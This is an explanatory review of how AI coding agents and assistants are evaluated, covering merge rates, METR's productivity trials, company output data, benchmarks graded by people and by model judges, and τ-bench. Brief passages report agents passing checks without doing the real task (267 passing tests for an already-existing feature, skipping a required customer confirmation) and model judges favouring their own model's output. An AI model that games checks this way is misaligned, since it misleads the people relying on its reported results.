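Agents now open large numbers of pull requests on GitHub, so researchers can count merges directly. The merge decisions are real, unlike those in METR's study, but nobody hides the author's identity or ensures that a review takes place. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of a human review, and another that only 35.7% of the rejected ones were clear failures by the agent. A low merge rate may therefore reflect how a project handles its pull requests more than the quality of the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 such pull requests by hand, likewise concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent.

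Whether maintainers accept code also depends on who sent it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites research on 659,501 pull requests made before agents arrived, in which an author's history with a project and ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than including tests did. METR's maintainers did not see authors' names. Agents also work in different projects, some of which merge nearly everything, so *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates a separate baseline merge rate for each repository to compare agents more fairly.

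Real projects allow the revisions that METR's design ruled out. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of pull requests by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Most were eventually merged, but nearly half of those were merged only after human revision. Judging the agent by its merge rate gives it credit for that human work.

Another study that *Merged, Not Measured* cites followed 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards. Researchers have therefore begun to count later repairs and to measure how long agents' code survives. *Who Finishes the Job?* compares follow-up fixes to agents' and humans' pull requests under the same conditions. Survival is harder to interpret, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that conclusions about agents' code depend on how researchers measure survival.

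## Developer trials: felt speed, measured time and released software

Merge and survival rates show what happened to a piece of code, but not how long it took to produce. METR measured that time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

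The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. The gap between felt and measured speed is the more lasting finding because it concerns how well people judge the help they get.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The 16 developers worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. They had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bug reports and feature requests they intended to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. METR paid them $150 an hour.

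The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI permitted and 110 without. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. Because they had defined each task before the coin flip, splitting the work into more pieces or producing longer code could not improve the result for AI. Most of the finished work also went through the project's own review, which checks more than SWE-bench's hidden tests do.

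METR calculated the change in time as

S = (average time with AI permitted / average time without AI) − 1.

The raw averages give a slowdown of 34%. But the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and adjusting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so it is clearer that AI slowed these developers than by how much.

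### The gap between felt and measured speed

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. On average, the developers forecast the equivalent of 76 minutes with AI, and after the study they estimated the equivalent of 80. The measured equivalent was 119 minutes. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions, which were further off, equivalent to 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

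The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They also reported the times on which the result depends. They went wrong when comparing a task with a version of it that they never did. A developer who fixes a bug with AI in two hours knows how long it took, but can only guess how long it would have taken without AI. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them require the same guess.

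The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the work feel faster.

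Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI, already knew their projects very well, and worked in large, complex codebases. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Much other programming is done under different conditions, and the researchers say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

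AI would have looked helpful in the same trial if the measure had been lines of code. Developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast. After adjusting for the 19% longer working time, that is roughly a quarter more lines per hour worked.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As in the first trial, the developers chose their own tasks, unlike the participants in RealHumanEval, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Pay fell to $50 an hour.

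In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues called the results an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. In the raw estimates below, negative numbers mean that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
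| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second row covers only the ten developers who came back, and its interval includes zero, so the 37-point difference between the first two rows is weak evidence of a change.

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, the trial underestimates the average speed-up. The pay cut probably made the problem worse.

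Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 55% on the other 20. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer withholds those 20 tasks, the trial measures 5%.

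Both arguments assume that developers know where AI helps most, although the first trial showed that they can badly misjudge its effect. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), offers some support for the assumption. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But the data exclude the withheld tasks, and AI may have helped much more with those.

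Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, work without AI looks faster than it is, which again hides some of AI's benefit.

Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it was, while leaving out time spent supervising the agent makes it look faster. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed. The time saved understates the benefit if a developer used AI to add more tests and documentation, and overstates it if the code was worse.

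Developers also chose different kinds of tasks because they had agents, so the time saved can exceed the value gained. An agent might take ten minutes to build a tool that would take a day by hand, but the developer might never have spent a day on it.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

### What METR has published since

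Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected this difference, since people may use AI for things that would otherwise not be worth doing, such as a nice-to-have dashboard.

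The survey measured beliefs, and METR gives reasons to think those beliefs are too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

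Even an accurate answer about coding speed would not show how much more a person gets done. In a July 2026 note on AI researchers, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula for the gain in total output:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose a researcher spent half their time coding and now codes three times as fast. If code and other work must be combined in fixed proportions (σ = 0), total output rises by a factor of 1.5. If extra code can partly replace other work (σ = 2), total output doubles.

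METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold tasks that suited AI. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

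METR has also studied a whole company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

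### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid some of a trial's problems because they include people who would never agree to work without AI. But they are usually counts of output, which can rise without more useful work getting done.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

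The researchers estimated AI's part in this with a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If a new user's output rises by 30% while that of comparable colleagues rises by 10%, the method attributes only the difference to AI. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5 at the level of use reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

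The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods estimated the average gain from adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes also rose, so developers apparently didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Public targets are prone to this kind of gaming, an example of Goodhart's law. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

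The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is only weak evidence that quality held up, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals per developer also increased by about 40% at the level of AI use in April 2026, and their share fell only because the total number of pull requests grew faster.

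The results also fit METR's first trial better than the doubling suggests. In repositories created since 2022, a developer's output rose by 44% after they adopted AI, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The projects in METR's trial were ten years old on average.

### From lines of code to downloads

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before people can use the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effects of AI further into this process, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and tracked both for 30 weeks.

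People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting increase in commits (saved sets of code changes). Commits rose 23% among adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, far less than the 109% for coding agents that work alongside the developer.

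The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autonomous agents are those that work on a task without supervision.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none measured | 30% |

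The same tools appear to increase output more than seventeenfold when measured in lines of code, nearly threefold in commits and by less than a third in releases. Each figure may be a fair measure of its own stage, but it is a mistake to use an early one to estimate a later one, as a company does when it reports an increase in code as an increase in productivity.

The often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity is the sum of estimated increases in commits across different groups of adopters, including autocomplete users from 2022 and agent users from 2025. It therefore doesn't describe what happened to any one group. The release estimates come from a much smaller sample, because the method requires developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. Among Claude Code users, for example, the release estimate is based on 2,800 developers and the commit estimate on 17,346.

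Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, such as review. They fitted it to the autocomplete results and obtained an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for that human work. In the fitted model, slightly more than tripling the code raises output at the next stage by about 54%, close to the 51% they measured for files changed. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 59% if the human work stayed the same. The model is highly simplified, and a good fit to the numbers used to build it doesn't prove that review is the cause.

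Other evidence does point to review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and also found that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

New iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026, but measures of use did not rise with them. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. The share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

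These trends cover whole marketplaces, so they don't show what happened to apps made with AI. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users didn't find them. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app may replace another without raising total use. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which may meet a need even if only a few people use it.

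## Games, web pages and professional documents: work judged by people

Releases and downloads do not show whether people liked an app once they opened it, which is most of what matters for a game. Developers make games for players to enjoy, so players' preference is close to task success itself rather than a proxy for it. The same is partly true of web pages, slide decks and logos, which have to please a reader or a client. The case for using human judgment is therefore strongest for this kind of work.

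### Games that pass their tests

In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents build browser games from a set of 108 written designs and scored the games in three ways. Each agent started with an empty folder and had to find or generate its own 3D models. A typical build took 700 to 1,100 tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or running a program.

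The functional tests check a game's rules without using the screen image. For example, the design for a kart race calls for a gauge that fills while the kart drifts, so a test can steer a stationary kart and confirm that the gauge stays empty. The requirements are the same for every agent, but the test code has to fit each game because the agents organise their programs differently.

In agent playtesting, a model plays each game and records its key moments. A model judge then scores how good the 3D scenes look and how playable each moment seems. Finally, people play two games built from the same design, without knowing which agents made them, and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into each agent's expected win rate against an average opponent.

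| Model | Functional tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Players' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 were level on the functional tests, yet players strongly preferred Astra's games. Playtesting detected part of this difference, mostly in the 3D presentation score. But it placed Kimi K3 well above GLM-5.3, while players ranked the two in the opposite order. The judge saw short, silent clips, while players saw a whole session. The testing software also had to help the model reach 63% of the recorded moments, for example by changing the game's state directly, so a game could earn credit for a scene that few players would reach.

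Bai and colleagues trace the players' preferences to how the agents checked their own work. Type checks and isolated unit tests, which run one piece of code at a time without drawing a frame, made up about 63% of debugging for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The two GPT agents spent about 90% of theirs on full builds, tests of the assembled game and checks in a live browser. Faults such as a badly placed camera, or a sword that passes through an enemy without hitting it, tend to appear only when the parts run together. More debugging of the same kind did not improve players' ratings. Sol ran nearly twice as many debugging commands per game as Astra and did better on the functional tests, but players rated the two alike.

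The explanation is plausible, but a sample of four agents is too small to establish it. Live browser checks, which come closest to what a player sees, made up a larger share of debugging for Kimi K3 (17%) and GLM-5.3 (21%) than for the GPT agents (8% and 11%), so the contrast comes entirely from full builds. The two GPT agents also shared a harness and a developer, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each had their own, so the harness may account for part of the difference. Kimi K3's games contained an average of 13 downloaded 3D models, which may not have matched one another in scale or orientation. Bai and colleagues give no vote counts or margins of error for the preference scores. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 won 27% and 31% of their comparisons before adjustment for opponents, so their order could be due to chance, but the GPT agents' lead is much larger.

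### Web pages and data reports

Automated scores can come close to people's choices if the grader uses the product as a person would. In *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores each web application while software tracks which parts of the code have run and directs the agent to the parts that have not. Model judges then score the application's looks, usability and whether it does what the user requested.

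People preferred the higher-scoring application in 168 of 197 comparisons (85%). Six annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes beforehand, which probably raised agreement. Agreement was 74% when the two scores were nearly equal and 98% (49 of 50) when they differed by at least 0.75 on a standardised scale. In the one exception, the person chose a polished application that crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked.

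Replacing the judge model left 130 of 136 pairs of models in the same order, but the average usability score rose from 60 to 76. The benchmark is therefore better for ranking models than for deciding whether an application is good enough to release.

People who read a data analysis can miss errors more serious than a crash. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where users submit their own data and questions, then choose between two complete reports. Users gave reasons for 1,751 votes, citing completeness in 61% of them, accuracy in 48%, better charts in 32% and speed in 11%. Reports with more figures and tables won more often, even after the researchers adjusted for which model wrote each report. Extra words gave no detectable advantage once the researchers accounted for the other features, whereas unadjusted votes on chat leaderboards favor long answers.

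Sun and colleagues showed 500 of the pairs to three model judges, which agreed with the users' choices 66 to 67% of the time. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these, and the judges chose it in 25 to 29. One pair concerned survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event such as death to happen. The user preferred the report with stronger charts, but the judges preferred the other, and two of them noted that it properly handled people whose outcome was unknown.

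The judges decided which report was more correct, so these cases do not prove that the users were wrong. With only 37 pairs, the users' choices are also consistent with an even split. There is still a risk that users will prefer the less correct report, because they may notice a missing chart but overlook a faulty statistical method. User preference is a better measure of success for games, which are meant to be enjoyed, than for analyses, which can persuade a reader and still lead to a bad decision.

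### Two questions about professional work

Experts can spot faults that ordinary users miss, but their verdict also depends on the question they are asked, as two benchmarks from October 2025 illustrate. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Graders may still have recognized some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

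*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for paying clients. The projects include 3D animation, architecture, video, games and data analysis. Evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work met that standard.

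| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model's version better than the expert's, as good, or worse? | Is it as good as the freelancer's, and would a client accept it? |
| Tasks | 220 graded, from a set of 1,320 | 240 projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Grading | Experts, over an hour per comparison | Majority of three evaluators, 11 minutes each on average |
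| Best first result | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

The GDPval results are now several model generations old. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Claude Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

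### Why the scores differ so much

The questions explain less of the gap than they might seem to. On GDPval, a sound document counts as a loss if the expert's is better. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5's losing work. These reviewers rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and preferred another 23% to the human version. The rest, nearly half, was acceptable but weaker than the expert's. Asking only whether the work was usable would therefore have raised GPT-5's score.

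The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index's standard as work that "a paying client would actually accept", but the automation rate counts only work at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators' scale has no clear place for work that a client would accept but that is slightly worse than the freelancer's. By contrast, GDPval can record a win even when neither version is good enough to use.

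Differences between the tasks probably account for most of the gap. The freelance projects took people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks on average, and win rates in GDPval fell as tasks got longer. Many projects also required media that the agents of 2025 handled badly. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and others drew houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. The agents did better on sound effects, logos and interactive charts. But neither study asked graders both questions about the same work, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the question and how much from the tasks.

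An almost acceptable project counts the same as an empty file in the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare agents directly. Manus was rated 98 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, equivalent to winning about 64% of comparisons, although their automation rates were only 2.5% and 0.8%, respectively. Agents can improve considerably before the automation rate changes, and then a modest improvement may make many projects acceptable.

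Where a professional sets the threshold also determines how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider someone who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H.

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the share of the model's work that the professional keeps. On GDPval, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes, while M was less than 5 minutes for GPT-5. If the professional keeps only the 39% that GPT-5 won, the average task takes 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If they also keep the losing work that reviewers considered usable, w rises to about 82% and the work goes about 2.2 times as fast. If they keep less than 28%, using the model takes longer than working without it. The calculation leaves out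 the harm from serious mistakes, and reviewers rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work catastrophic.

Both benchmarks also leave out much of a professional's job. GDPval's prompts supply context that a worker would normally have to gather, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require discussion with the client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that high scores would not show that AI can automate whole professions.

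### How often experts agree

Human graders disagree even about good human work. METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of previously merged patches. On GDPval, two experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This measure counts a tie against a win or loss as half agreement.

Such disagreement limits the score a model can get. Suppose one version of each document is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently identifies the better version with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 71% agreement implies that q is about 82%. A model whose work was always better than the human's would win only about 82% of the comparisons, and one whose work was better 90% of the time would win about 76%. More comparisons would make these figures more precise but would not raise them. Using the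 majority verdict of three experts on each document would help, because the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

Real disagreements between experts may be differences of taste, with no single right answer. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so two competent experts could reasonably prefer different models. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's, so the 82% limit depends on which models are being judged.

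The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this doesn't show that they recognised the same successes. Almost all the work failed, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95.1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues audited the submissions that evaluators had accepted, and they expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

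### Checking a model judge

Many benchmarks use model judges in place of experts. To validate a judge, researchers have the model and several people grade the same work, then compare how often the model agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other.

Patwardhan and colleagues' experimental judge, which ran on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another. Under the simple model above, the judge would identify the better document about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. The judge agreed with experts less often about work by OpenAI's stronger models. This fits other evidence that models favour their own output, so average agreement can hide a bias that affects a ranking.

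Validation samples are often small. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a model judge on GDPval tasks and reports that the judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. The true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 86%, so the judge could be nearly useless or very good.

Better grading criteria can make judges more consistent. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), three model judges graded 92 attempts to turn a visual design into a working web page. The study measured their agreement with kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.46 with criteria written by a language model and 0.60 with criteria written by experienced engineers. The engineers' criteria referred to visible events, such as whether the agent had created a file of shared colours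 and fonts before building components. Because judges can agree and still be wrong, the study also collected human preferences, which supported the main division in the ranking.

Model judges can also grade qualities that tests miss. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 software tasks with 1,287 criteria written by senior engineers. In one task, a user of a charity app wants to split donations between organisations, which the app can already do. Claude Opus 5.5 built the feature and wrote 267 passing tests. The criteria reward an agent for pointing out that the feature already exists. An attempt passes only if the judge finds that it meets every criterion in the two most serious categories.

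To test possible judges, Heiner and colleagues had two engineers label attempts at five tasks from a wider pool. The table gives each grader's agreement with the first engineer.

| Grader | Same verdict on a criterion (293 verdicts) | Same choice of better attempt (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Second engineer | 85% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 9 |

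On single criteria, the models agreed with the first engineer about as often as the second engineer did. This is encouraging, but whenever all the model graders reached the same verdict, the engineers could see it before settling on their own, which probably raised all the agreement rates. The figures for choosing the better attempt are very imprecise. Astra's 9 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 32% to 84%. Heiner and colleagues chose the benchmark's actual judge, GPT-6 Sol, after an internal comparison that included these labels, but they give no agreement figures for it.

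A judge that agrees with engineers on 85% of single criteria may also agree with them less often on whether an attempt passes. On average, a task has about six criteria that can fail an attempt. If the judge has an independent 15% chance of disagreeing with an engineer on each one, it will pass only 38% of the attempts that the engineer would pass. The real figure may be higher, since errors tend to cluster and the most serious criteria may be easier to judge. Measuring it would require engineers to grade whole attempts by the benchmark's pass rule.

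## τ-bench: customer service with simulated customers

Some results in customer service, such as refunds, can be checked in the company's database without anyone's judgment. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. This widely used test grades agents mainly by checking such records. The agent talks with a language model that plays the customer.

### One return request, step by step

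*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives the company's policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's database. The shop's database holds records of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and seven of the shop's 15 tools can change these records.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Only the model that plays Davis receives these instructions, so the agent has to learn what she wants from her messages.

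The agent first identifies the customer and looks up the order. The shop allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. Returning the bottle would refund $54.04, while exchanging the other items would save $41.64. The agent should tell her both amounts, get her confirmation, and call the return tool with the right order, item and credit card. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.

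Software then compares the final database with the correct one, which the researchers prepared in advance. To pass, the agent must leave the database in exactly that state, and its messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up records in any order and otherwise word its replies in any way. This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the instructions must specify every choice that would change the database, such as which card receives the refund.

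### What the grade leaves out

The grade doesn't measure tone, clarity or the customer's effort. An agent could pass this task while being rude, asking Davis ten unnecessary questions, or quoting both amounts without explaining which was which. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could also pass without asking her to confirm the return, although the shop's policy requires this.

In some tasks the correct outcome is to change nothing, such as when the policy forbids what the customer wants. An agent that refuses without explanation then leaves the database in the same state as one that patiently explains the rule. The advantage of grading by the database state is that an agent can't make up for failing to issue a refund by writing a polished message.

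### pass^k and pass@k

A company also needs to know whether an agent handles the same request properly every time. τ-bench measures this with pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p multiplied by itself k times. The benchmark averages this over all tasks:

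pass^k = average of p^k.

Programming tests often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = average of [1 − (1 − p)^k].

pass@k suits work where someone can try several answers and keep one that works. A customer whose refund went to the wrong card has no such choice.

An agent with a 0.9 chance of success on one task and 0.5 on another has an average success rate of 0.7. Its chances of four successes in a row are 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and 0.5⁴ = 0.06, so pass^4 is their average, 0.36, while pass@4 is 0.97. Raising the average success rate to the fourth power gives 0.24, which is too low because it treats the tasks as equally hard. If the agent always succeeded on 70% of tasks and always failed on the rest, pass^4 would still be 0.7. If pass^k falls steeply as k grows, the agent is therefore erratic, whereas a shallow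 fall means that it keeps failing the same tasks.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k). If six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 70 sets of four contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.21. Raising the observed success rate to the kth power, here 0.75⁴ = 0.32, is simpler but gives estimates that are too high on average.

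### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best model in the original tests, GPT-4o, passed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. If those tasks had all been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have passed some of them reliably and failed others most of the time.

Removing the policy document lowered GPT-4o's retail score by only 4 points but lowered its airline score from 33% to 11%. The retail tasks therefore tested common sense more than the ability to follow a company's rules.

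Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, with tasks that the customer must help solve. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with spoken conversations and a banking section in which the agent must search 698 documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that the best text agents by then passed about 85% of the tasks used to compare them with voice agents, while voice agents passed 26 to 38% with realistic noise, accents and interruptions. On the banking tasks, GPT-5.2 passed about 25%, and the best result was only 40% even when the agent received exactly the documents it needed. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) gives 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in May. All these scores predate the current leading models.

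### Faults in the tasks

Comparing the final database exactly with an answer key can produce wrong grades if the key is wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of agent results, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. The best agent on that page passed 58.8% of the 50 tasks. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps only the other 26 tasks, the best score was 83.1%.

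*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) reviewed every task and estimated that faults in the tasks had limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. An agent would fail some tasks by following the policy. In one retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, it required giving a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking.

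The instructions for 31 airline tasks and 53 retail tasks also lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the answer key accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
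| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

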